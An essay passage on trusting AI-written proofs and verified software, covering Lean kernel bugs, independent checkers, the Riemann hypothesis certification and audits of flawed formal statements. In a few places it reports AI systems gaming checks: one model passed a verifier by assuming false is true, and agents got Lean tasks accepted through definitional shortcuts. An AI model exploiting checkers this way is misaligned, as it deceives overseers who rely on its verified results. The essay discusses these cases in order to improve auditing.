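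An AI that gains from passing a check has an incentive to look for bugs in the checker. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But Philipp cites a model that learned to pass a different tool, a program verifier, by inserting the assumption that false is true, from which it could prove anything. Users can catch that trick by listing every assumption a proof depends on, but the list may not reveal a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs.

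### Checkers with their own proofs

People had already started writing more kernels when the Collatz disproof appeared, and a public collection now has 36. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, thought the real remedy was a checker proven never to accept a false theorem. Such a proof would rule out programming mistakes and address the suspicion that Lean's logic itself was flawed.

On 30 July, Breitner asked Claude to build something less ambitious, a checker that justifies each of its own steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. It would translate every Lean expression into a set. Whenever it simplified one expression into another, it would prove that both stood for the same set. Within a few weeks, it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made it too slow, and he abandoned it. The project left behind a tool that takes Lean's complicated definitions,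 including the kind behind the July bug, and rebuilds them from a few basic ones. He later created con-leche, a checker with a proof of correctness that covers every input, so it doesn't have to justify each step as it runs.

Philipp's project shows that people needn't read the checker's code either. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote more than 87,000 lines of Rust for three checkers, together with the proofs that they are correct. For the SAT checker, the central theorem is

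$$\text{accepted} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the input file contains a formula } f \text{ and } f \text{ has no solution}.$$

A person reviews the theorem's statement, and other programs check the proof. So each checker is also a result that people can check without understanding it.

This worked only because reviewers tried to break the parts that the proofs didn't cover. One component of the system translates claims about programs into formulas. It passed all its own tests throughout development, but four of the first six independent reviews found serious faults. In one case, two programs read the same carefully chosen symbol differently, so the system certified a false claim. The reviewers were also AI agents, from the same family of models as the agents that wrote the code, and Philipp warns that they may share blind spots.

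### Certifying the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

By the time Levent Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026, Lean's users had a good idea of how a false proof might get through. The proof consists of 17 million lines in 175,187 files, and nobody proposed to read it. The Riemann hypothesis itself takes up one line. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \neq 1,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\} \;\Longrightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

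Here *s* is a complex number, ζ is the Riemann zeta function and Re(*s*) is the real part of *s*. Experts in number theory and Lean had already vetted this definition.

The volunteers first had to make sure that the files didn't prove something else under the same name. They wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and relied only on Mathlib. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the files on their own machines and obtained the same raw proof.

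Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the details of his checks as they ran. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the three axioms that the proof uses. All three are standard in Lean, so nobody had slipped in an extra assumption to get the result. The list also contains no axiom of the kind Lean adds when a proof relies on the outcome of compiled code. Szeider's tool takes this common shortcut with its SAT checker, so users of his theorems have to trust Lean's compiler as well.

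Sutherland compiled the files with Lean 4.33.1, which still contained the fault behind the absurd proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so compiling them without errors was far from enough. Lean files can also contain programs that run during compilation and could interfere with the kernel. The volunteers therefore exported the finished proof as plain data, about 62 gigabytes, and gave that to separate checkers. Nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and Con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64. Lean4lean worked from the compiled files and passed all 175,187, although five needed a higher step limit.

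Older versions of con-leche and of con-ron, a second checker with a proof of correctness, stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof because it used a kind of definition that they didn't support. By the next day, con-leche, con-ron and Lean's official kernel had all accepted it. The communities then certified the proof, noting that neither verified checker can accept a false proof if set theory is sound.

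These precautions mattered more here than they would have for a surprising result, because a false proof of something people already believe could go unchallenged for much longer. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis. Most also believe the Collatz conjecture, so a disproof of it was bound to attract suspicion.

### Proofs that reveal nothing

A zero-knowledge proof is the extreme case of checking without understanding. Suppose a company knows how to colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, and wants to convince a customer of this without revealing the colouring. The company swaps the three colours around at random and covers every country with a card. The customer picks a border, and the company removes the cards from the two countries on either side so the customer can see whether their colours differ. They then repeat the process, and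 the company swaps the colours at random again before each round.

The customer sees only two different colours each time, chosen at random, and so learns nothing about the colouring. But if no valid colouring existed, at least one border would have matching colours in every round. On a map with 100 borders, the customer would have at least a 1 percent chance of picking it each time. The chance that a cheating company survives 2,000 rounds is at most

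$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{2000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9},$$

or about two in a billion.

Computer scientists can turn the question of whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length into a colouring problem of this kind. So Alpöge could in principle have convinced people that he had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without showing them any of it. Philipp mentions that the same idea works for certificates that a list of clauses has no solution. Yu and Jia list people, kernels and zero-knowledge checkers among those that might one day accept mathematical proofs.

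The customer ends up with excellent evidence but no understanding, so understanding isn't necessary for knowing that a statement is true. But a recording of the 2,000 rounds wouldn't convince anyone else, because the company and the customer could have agreed on the borders in advance. Hiding the proof also makes a faulty checker harder to detect. If Kumar had given only a zero-knowledge proof that Lean's kernel accepted his file, Gopinathan would have had no false proof to cut down. Alice's machine, which burns each proof after checking it, has the same weakness. A certificate is worth keeping even if nobody will ever understand it, because people can run a better checker on it later.

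### What people still have to trust

Anyone who relies on a verified checker must trust whatever checked the checker's proof of correctness. This is less circular than it looks because the proof concerns one fixed program. People can take their time examining the proof and check it with several tools before the AI submits anything, and an AI that later writes a malicious certificate can't change the proof.

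They also have to trust Lean's logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, describes a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner. Werner showed how to translate set theory into a logic closely related to Lean's, and how to translate that logic back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in the logic would therefore produce a contradiction in that stronger set theory. Nobody can prove set theory consistent without assuming something at least as strong, but mathematicians have relied on it for about a century, and a contradiction there would cause much bigger problems than a bad certificate.

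A check depends on compilers and hardware as well as on logic. Yu and Jia recall the 1994 Pentium processor, which gave wrong answers to some divisions, and a lecture in which Ken Thompson showed that a corrupted compiler can sabotage a program whose source code is flawless. Repeating a check on different machines makes a random fault very unlikely to go unnoticed. It protects less against deliberate sabotage of a compiler that all the machines use, which is a good reason to have kernels written in several programming languages.

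A formally verified checker can still print the wrong verdict. In one of Philipp's tests, an altered version of a verified checker printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The altered program passed formal verification because the proof covered the checker's decision but not the message it printed. His project has since extended the proof and locked the remaining output code against changes.

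With these precautions, the first premise is very strong, and people can establish it without understanding the result. Understanding would add little. Mathematicians who read Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem missed its error for eleven years, and following every idea in a proof would not reveal a bug in the kernel. The premise is considerably weaker in everyday use. If the water company runs one kernel once, in whatever version it has installed, and then deletes the proof, it has much less reason to trust its dam than mathematicians had to trust the Riemann hypothesis.

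## Verification and validation in engineering

Validation checks the second premise, that the specification expresses what the users need. In *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, the software engineer Barry Boehm (1984) expressed the difference between verification and validation as two questions: "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation.

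NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* gives procedures for answering these questions. Engineers can answer both by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. To verify a product, the development team compares it with an approved list of requirements. To validate it, the team has typical users try it under realistic conditions and checks whether it serves the customer's purpose. Validation starts earlier than this, because the team asks customers to confirm the requirements before building anything. A group in West Virginia that is independent of the developers also verifies and validates NASA's most critical software.

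At the water company's dam, the proof checker handles verification. For validation, the operators could connect the program to a simulator, replay fifty years of rainfall and watch the gates. They would soon notice if the lake emptied, without having to read the 50,000 lines of code. But a trial covers only the cases that somebody tries, not every case in the model as a proof does. A program that fails only when a huge storm follows a very dry spring might handle all fifty years correctly.

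Some programmers thought decades ago that proofs of correctness addressed the wrong problem. In *Letter to the Editor* (1979), a programmer with ten years' experience in statistical and economic software could not recall one occasion when such a proof would have been useful. The letter divided serious errors into bugs in a program and errors in its specification, and a proof that the program meets its specification rules out only the bugs.

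### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that a general and completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". The argument has three steps:

1. A proof shows that one formal statement follows from others.
2. A computer running a program is a physical object, not a formal statement.
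3. So a proof can't show that a formal statement describes the computer correctly.

Fetzer accepted that people can prove things about an algorithm, which is abstract. A running program has physical effects, and people learn about those by observation, which always leaves some uncertainty.

In the dam's model, the water level *h* is a number, and a proof can show that it never exceeds 40. Whether that number matches the depth of the real lake depends on a gauge that could freeze or clog with mud. The company could add the gauge to the model by assuming that its reading is always within two centimetres of the true level. It could then prove more, but someone would still have to check whether the real gauge is that accurate.

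The same difficulty arises between a specification and the need behind it. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) call it the "grounding regress" in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*. Suppose the company wants a machine to check that its specification expresses what it needs. The machine can only compare formal texts, so someone must first write the need down formally. That text is a second specification, and the company must then ask whether it expresses the need. The regress stops only when a person judges that a formal text means what it should.

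Fetzer's article provoked many angry letters. One of them, *Editorial Process Verification*, accused him of misrepresenting the field, which it said had never aimed for an absolute guarantee. Peter Ladkin (2019) offers a short refutation in *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is a statement that is always true, every program meets it and the proof takes one step, so verification is possible. This is correct, but meeting such a specification guarantees nothing about what the program does.

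In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise reviewed the more thoughtful replies. Bevier, Smith and Young argued that if engineers model a computer down to its logic gates, the remaining gap between model and machine is too small to matter. They regarded verification as a physical science that makes very accurate predictions. Dobson and Randell distinguished evidence from explanation. They held that a proof gives people a reason to believe that a program will work but need not explain why it works. People who would use an AI's results without understanding them take much the same position.

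Barwise thought that Fetzer had described a feature of all applied mathematics. A theorem about a bridge is strictly a theorem about a model of the bridge, and engineers rely on it because they have good reasons to trust the model. Fetzer did not dispute this, and in an online post to a critic he insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. The rest of his argument still matters because it means that no certificate can establish the second or third premise.

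Barwise gave two reasons for trusting a model. People may have built the thing it describes and understand it reasonably well, or they may have found that the model's predictions come true. The first reason still applies when a restricted AI writes software for an ordinary computer, because engineers understand the computer even if they can't follow the program. It doesn't apply when the AI designs a physical device whose workings nobody can explain, so engineers would have to rely much more on testing.

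Defenders of checking can accept Fetzer's argument, because the judgements it requires are about the specification and the model rather than the program or its proof. This reply is logically sound, but it doesn't show that people make these judgements well when they can't follow the result. The evidence on that comes from systems that failed.

### Failures outside the proof

The developers of CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, proved that the code it produces behaves like the program it was given. Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it and other compilers on randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs in total. Every other compiler had bugs in the middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. In about six years of processor time, they found none in CompCert's middle stages, which were covered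 by the proofs.

Random testing, which requires no insight into how a compiler works, did expose errors in CompCert. Some were in the part that first reads the source code, which the proof did not cover at the time. Two others came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert had produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, and the description had no rule against this. The assembler, the program that handles CompCert's output next, rejected the instruction.

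Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, they report finding 16 bugs by reading code and testing. Eleven were in the ordinary code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the verified protocols. One system could lose data if it crashed while saving a snapshot of its state.

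Reading helped here, but the bugs were in specifications, tools and connecting code, which people would still have to examine even if an AI had written the verified part. The researchers also built a testing toolkit that automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Most of the bugs, like the PowerPC errors, count against the third premise because the proofs relied on false assumptions about the verified program's surroundings.

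KRACK, a Wi-Fi flaw, is a clearer failure of the second premise. When a phone joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that an attacker could read traffic without violating either property.

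The phone encrypts each packet by combining it with a string of bits, the keystream, which it computes from the key and a counter. It must never use the same keystream twice. An attacker can block the phone's final reply, so that the access point sends its third message again. The phone then installs the same key a second time and resets the counter, so two packets *m*₁ and *m*₂ end up with the same keystream *k*. Writing ⊕ for the operation that gives 1 wherever two strings of bits differ and 0 wherever they agree, the encrypted packets satisfy

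$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = (m_1 \oplus k) \oplus (m_2 \oplus k) = m_1 \oplus m_2.$$

The keystream has cancelled out. Many packets have predictable contents, and an attacker who can guess the contents of one of the two packets can work out the other. The key stays secret, as was proved, but the proof included no condition on how often a device may install the key.

Vanhoef discovered this when he looked at the handshake code in the operating system OpenBSD while checking a claim for a different paper. He saw the function that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. Of the four failures described here, this one supports the critics most, because he noticed a missing condition by reading the solution, not through a test or an accident.

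This case doesn't show that reading the solution was the only way to catch the problem. Cryptographers commonly knew the rule against reusing a keystream, so the people who wrote the specification could have included it without seeing any code. A tester who replayed each message could also have found the problem. Still, the handshake had been in use for more than a decade, and nobody seems to have done either. Many engineers had read and written such code in those years without noticing the problem.

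On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, and two people died. Nobody had formally proved its software correct, but the software did what its requirement said. Spoilers are panels on the wings that press a landing aircraft onto its wheels, and they would be extremely dangerous if they opened fully in flight. The software therefore extended them only if

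$$(\text{load on left gear} \geq 6.3\ \text{t and load on right gear} \geq 6.3\ \text{t}) \ \text{ or } \ \text{wheel speed} > 72\ \text{knots}.$$

Reverse thrust required a minimum load on both main landing gears. The pilots expected a crosswind and landed with the right wing low, so the left gear touched down about nine seconds after the right. The right wheels were sliding on a film of water and spun too slowly to meet the other condition, a minimum wheel speed. During those nine seconds, the system did not register that the aircraft was on the ground. High speed and an unexpected tailwind also contributed to the accident. Airbus later lowered the required load.

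Understanding the solution was not enough here. The rule fits on one line, and its designers knew exactly how it worked and why they wanted it, but they failed to allow for a fast landing on one wheel in heavy rain. A simulator could have shown them the problem if someone had thought to try that landing.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

In these older projects, experts spent years on each proof and knew their systems in detail. In *Prediction*, Martin Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to greatly reduce the work that proofs require. He wrote that he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review that code, and that he would then prefer the AI's code to handwritten software.

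Within a year, Anthropic and the company Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), so nobody will read them all.

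The specifications came from tests that already existed. Google's OSS-Fuzz project looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program enormous numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Each test enters a library at a particular point. For 239 of these entry points, Claude proved a statement of the form

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ smaller than 64 MB:}\quad \text{the test program exits normally on } x.$$

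A normal exit means that the program did not crash, make a memory-safety error (such as writing outside the memory set aside for some data) or fail an assertion (a condition that programmers write into the code because it should always hold).

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions under which the proofs hold. They apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V chips, with a fixed amount of memory and a modelled version of Linux. They don't cover larger inputs or parts of a library that the tests never reach, and they don't rule out other kinds of bug. Where Claude patched a library before proving it, the guarantee covers the patched version, not older copies still in use.

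A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy this specification, like the sorting program that returned an empty list. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such errors, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a program that accepts a blank password may never crash. To rule out that bug, someone has to write a specification that mentions passwords.

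Sometimes engineers can check code against an existing specification instead of writing a new one. OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for a compression format called zlib conforms to the format's published standard. An empty file would not satisfy that standard. Engineers have used it for decades, so they have much better reason to trust it than a new specification.

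Security properties need more elaborate statements. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved properties of Signal, the messaging app that Tegmark's group had also chosen. One is that a thief who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The proofs are about the machine code itself, so there is less room than there was with Wi-Fi for a flaw to enter when the protocol is turned into a program.

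The proofs take up about 6.5 million lines. They rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules describing the processor, and people have to trust those lines. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need more than three weeks of full-time work to read them once. People guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications, which gave them a chance to notice omissions.

Engineers can also reduce the number of things they have to trust. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Malte Leip (2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 chips, which are much more common than RISC-V. Because the proof is about the finished machine code, a bug in the compiler can't undermine it. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Alperen Keles (2026) welcomes this approach but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem, since the models of the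 chip and of Linux still need checking. He also doubts that anyone can write a complete specification for software that people use directly. A database has fairly exact rules, but he compares a user interface to a car seat, for which no formula exists.

Keles raises a further problem with proofs that are easy to produce. When a proof took years, people assumed that its authors would not risk their reputations on a trivial property. Other researchers reviewed the work, built on it, and still found bugs. An AI can now produce proofs far faster than people can examine what those proofs establish. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that verifies software, agree in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models.

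*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, from the software company Succinct, shows how such a mistake can arise. It describes a small project to verify the mathematics in one of the company's own papers. An error in the definitions that everyone had to trust made one theorem weaker than the paper's claim. A proof of the weaker theorem would have been easier and would have passed the check, but Claude proved the stronger version along the way. An AI given only the formal statement could not have known that the paper claimed more.

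## Checked theorems whose formal statement misses the question

Pure mathematics tests the second premise more cleanly than engineering does, because a theorem about whole numbers doesn't depend on physical measurements that could be faulty. Once a sound checker has verified the proof, the only possible error left is that the formal statement doesn't express the intended question.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the blog Xena, gives a short example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Somebody might write this in Lean as

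$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \geq 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

Suppose Fermat's Last Theorem is stated in Lean as *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* in ℕ with *n* > 2. This statement is false because Lean's ℕ includes zero, and if *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0 and *n* is 3, both sides equal 0. Lean still compiles it, because compiling a statement only checks that it is well-formed.

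This mistake is fairly harmless because no valid proof of the statement exists, and a capable AI would soon return the zeros as counterexamples. An error that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, as with the sorting program.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes such an error in a problem about the smallest period of a sequence, the smallest positive *N* for which the sequence repeats every *N* steps. The formal version required that no number below *N* be a period. But Lean counts 0 as a period of every sequence, so no positive *N* could meet the condition. The theorem assumed this condition, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so a trivial proof was enough.

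### Audits of formal statements

That problem came from one of five collections that researchers use to test AI provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of these collections. The checks flagged 4,833 possible defects, and in 398 cases Lean confirmed a fault, such as a counterexample or conditions that nothing satisfies. These figures count the same problem several times if it appears in several versions, so they aren't error rates. Many warnings concerned Lean's arithmetic conventions, such as 2 − 3 equaling 0 in the natural numbers and division by zero giving 0.

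The errors are worse when an AI writes the statements and people check only whether the file compiles. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes software for translating the theorems in research papers into Lean. In its first run, all five files were empty, and an empty file compiles. After the developers ruled out empty files and tightened their instructions, the software produced a correct definition with no theorem. Later it stated only one direction of an "if and only if".

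*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents translated CompCert, the verified C compiler, into Lean. The first audit of the whole project found 1,091 propositions that had become "True", which anyone can prove in one word. The developers restored them before relying on any further checks.

A proof can be rejected even when its formal statement is correct. Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested a small model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, on 659 university competition problems. With their search method, it appeared to solve 44. They then had Lean list the axioms behind every accepted proof, which disqualified 19 of the 44. All 19 depended on "sorry", a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a result without proof, and a software bug had hidden the placeholder from the usual scan. The statements of those 19 theorems may still have been correct. The same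 audit disqualified no proofs by the two other models they tested, and Bodla and Yang stress that the audit does not establish what a theorem means.

Listing the axioms a proof uses won't reveal a bad definition. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) cite a group of AI agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition. They also cite a theorem about the motion of particles that Lean accepted, but that was true only because a class of functions in its statement contained nothing but the zero function. A human review found the flaw.

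### How much people have to read

The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes one line because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. But Buzzard reports that a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't have.

The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file containing the theorem's statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. Reading those 5,600 lines at 200 lines an hour would take 28 hours, and the reader would have to know the groups well enough to spot an error. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

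Sometimes the Lean code doesn't state the result in the paper. Buzzard counts about 38 such cases among 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code in October 2026. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more.

A gap like this can be harmless. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six OpenAI papers dated 4 December, which present infinitely many "exotic" spheres, spaces with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. The Lean proof covers only one, but one is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. In both cases, readers can find the gap by comparing two statements, without following either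 proof.

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much there is to read in ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the statements introduce 218 definitions of their own, and a reader has to compare each one with the standard meaning. OpenAI's records list AI agents as the reviewers.

People can do this reading if they choose to. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in quantum computing theory in which language models wrote all the Lean code. An author of the original paper joined the team in reading the main theorem and every definition beneath it, down to Lean's basic terms. They were checking for a weakened conclusion or an extra assumption, and relied on Lean to check the proof.

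### Six kinds of mismatch

Kallel and El Louadi sort the ways in which a formal statement can miss its question into six kinds:

1. Quantifiers in the wrong order. In the proof of the Kepler conjecture, Hales bounded the density of a packing within radius *r* by π/√18 + *c*/*r*. He let *c* depend on the packing, but the intended statement needed one *c* for all packings.
2. A substitute for the original claim. Hales's team did not define density as a limit. They proved a bound for a finite container, with an error that becomes negligible as the container grows, and got back to the usual claim by an informal argument.
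3. Home-made definitions. OpenAI's statements about spherical codes, which are arrangements of points on a sphere, use 60 of them for four theorems.
4. A range that is too narrow. Lean sorts its objects into levels called universes. One of OpenAI's definitions tests a group only against spaces on the group's own level, and an expert has to decide whether the others matter.
5. A condition that the proof may establish for the wrong object. This is how they classify the dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture.
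6. A home-made model of computation. OpenAI's theorem about the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, defines its own Turing machines and its own version of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

These mismatches vary in importance. For any fixed packing, *c*/*r* tends to zero as *r* grows, so Hales's weaker bound still implies the Kepler conjecture. Kallel and El Louadi present their list as a guide for auditors, not as a list of proven mistakes.

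### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

A group is a system of reversible operations, such as the rotations of a ball. Mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra from any group, and different groups sometimes produce the same algebra. Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens when one of the groups meets two conditions. One is property (T), a form of rigidity. The other, ICC, requires every element *g* except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements *hgh*⁻¹ with *h* in the group.

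OpenAI announced a counterexample on 1 August 2026, with 37,000 lines of Lean. Zhou (2026) explains how it works in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*. OpenAI combined one group *H* with each of two simpler groups. In the first, adding any element to itself gives zero. In the second, some elements give zero only when four copies are added together. *H* has no elements of finite order apart from the identity, so only one of the combined groups contains an element of order four, and the two must be different. Their algebras match because each depends only on how *H* moves the points of a certain space, which is the same in both cases.

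A critique by J. L. Nielsen appeared the next day. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！* (梦晨, 2026), a Chinese article about the critique, reports Nielsen's argument that one of the groups met neither condition and that the lemmas for ICC covered a transformed version of the group, missing its central elements. A central element is conjugate only to itself, so any central element besides the identity would violate ICC.

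Kallel and El Louadi report that a mathematician at OpenAI then rebutted the critique and that commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. They add that Nielsen's stated institution seemed to exist only as a website and that the text looked machine-generated. They still considered the dispute unresolved on 28 August. On 13 September theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, was still sharing the critique's abstract, which ends with the claim that the conjecture is open.

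It seems that an expert could have settled this dispute by reading the formal statement alone, though Kallel and El Louadi think nobody could settle this kind of dispute that way. The theorem asserts only that suitable groups exist, so the groups in the code would still be a counterexample even if they differed from those in OpenAI's written explanation. If a lemma had covered the wrong object, a sound kernel would have rejected the step that applied it to the right one. That leaves the definitions to check, and by Kallel and El Louadi's own account, OpenAI's statement defines ICC in the standard way. The whole statement, including its 22 definitions, is 223 lines long, and the expert would not have needed to understand the other 37,000 lines.

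Nielsen also wrote the objections in Lean, and they compiled. If Lean is sound, two proofs that seem to contradict each other must use different definitions or concern different groups. Critics could test this by trying to prove Nielsen's claim about OpenAI's group, using OpenAI's definitions. If they succeeded, their proof and OpenAI's theorem would together give a contradiction in Lean, which would matter much more than the conjecture.

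The conjecture is false in any case. Zhou found a different counterexample, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools, and wrote it up as a conventional paper that specialists can follow. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as meeting both conditions, and MathWorld, a reference site, now cites OpenAI's infinite family of groups as the answer to a further question. No expert seems to have published an audit of the 223 lines. Because mathematicians can understand Zhou's proof, they can settle the conjecture without that audit, although reading the statement would have been less work than finding a second counterexample.

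### Testing a statement

Defenders of checking can point to several ways to ensure that a statement is right. The simplest is to write it in terms from a vetted library. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis existed before Alpöge's proof, so the AI could not choose a convenient definition, and nobody had to understand the proof. But this only works when the library has the necessary terms, and Mathlib still lacks most of the sporadic groups.

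Mathematicians have accepted at least one other famous result without following its proof. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that there now seems to be little doubt about the result, although the written proof is mostly incomprehensible. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that the result concerns a fluid driven by an outside force, while the problem most people have in mind has no such force. The force is part of the theorem's statement, so people can notice it without understanding how the solution breaks down.

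People can test a new definition by using it to prove small facts they already know. For example, every finite group has property (T), and the integers under addition do not. If someone had accidentally replaced the definition of property (T) with "True", the first fact would be easy to prove and the second impossible. Writing these test lemmas requires a good understanding of the definition but not of the main proof. The tests can still miss an error that affects only unusual groups.

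*The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a more aggressive test. The conjecture is that all curved spaces of a certain kind belong to a known family, the Wolf spaces. The Lean proof assumes some published results, any of which could have been wrong or mistranslated into Lean. The team told a GPT-6 Astra agent to spend several hours trying to prove more than they thought possible, or to find a counterexample to one of the assumptions. They found two problems this way. One was a published claim that was false but faithfully translated, and the other was a mistranslation. The team also wants to construct the Wolf spaces in Lean, to check that the definition doesn't accidentally exclude every space, which would make the theorem worthless.

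Another approach is to have several people or AIs formalise the same question separately and then prove their versions equivalent. There is a trap in this. If *P* and *Q* are both theorems, then

$$P \Leftrightarrow Q$$

is also a theorem, whatever they are about. In this sense, Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. *SemantEq* (2026) deals with this by examining the finished proof of equivalence and accepting it only if it really uses one statement to derive the other. A program does this, so nobody needs to understand the proof of either theorem.

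Equivalent formal versions of a statement may still share a mistake. *M2F* (2026), a project that translates textbooks into Lean, relies on people to judge whether the formal statements are faithful, because AI reviewers may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the statements. Translations that disagree can be more informative. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) describes two translations of a claim that was false as written. Human reviewers had accepted the literal translation, while the one that added the missing condition had been rejected. Comparing the two exposed the fault in the original claim.

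Buzzard writes that by far the strongest reason to think Axiom stated the classification correctly is that its system proved the statement. The theorem puts every finite simple group on a list. If someone had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the statement would be false and have no proof. This check works without anyone understanding the proof, but it catches only errors that leave groups off the list. If a faulty definition let extra groups on, the theorem would become easier to prove.

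The evidence is stronger when the formal proof follows an argument that people already know. The LeBrun–Salamon team modelled theirs on ordinary written proofs, so a faulty definition was more likely to cause trouble at a step where they knew what should happen. Kallel and El Louadi similarly point out that in traditional refereeing, readers who worked through a proof line by line also checked, in passing, that the statement made sense. In these cases, understanding the proof helps people judge the statement, and they lose that help when an AI finds a proof nobody can follow.

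A proof can also be evidence that a formal statement misses the intended question. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of problem 124 on a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended, but nobody noticed until Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof.

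## Solutions that reveal a flaw in the problem as posed

The trivial proof of Erdős's problem 124 is one of many cases in which people learned that they had posed a problem badly only from a solution to it. These cases are the critics' best evidence, but it matters what people noticed. In some cases they understood how the solution worked, while in others they saw only an odd score or odd behaviour.

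### Why powerful searches find loopholes

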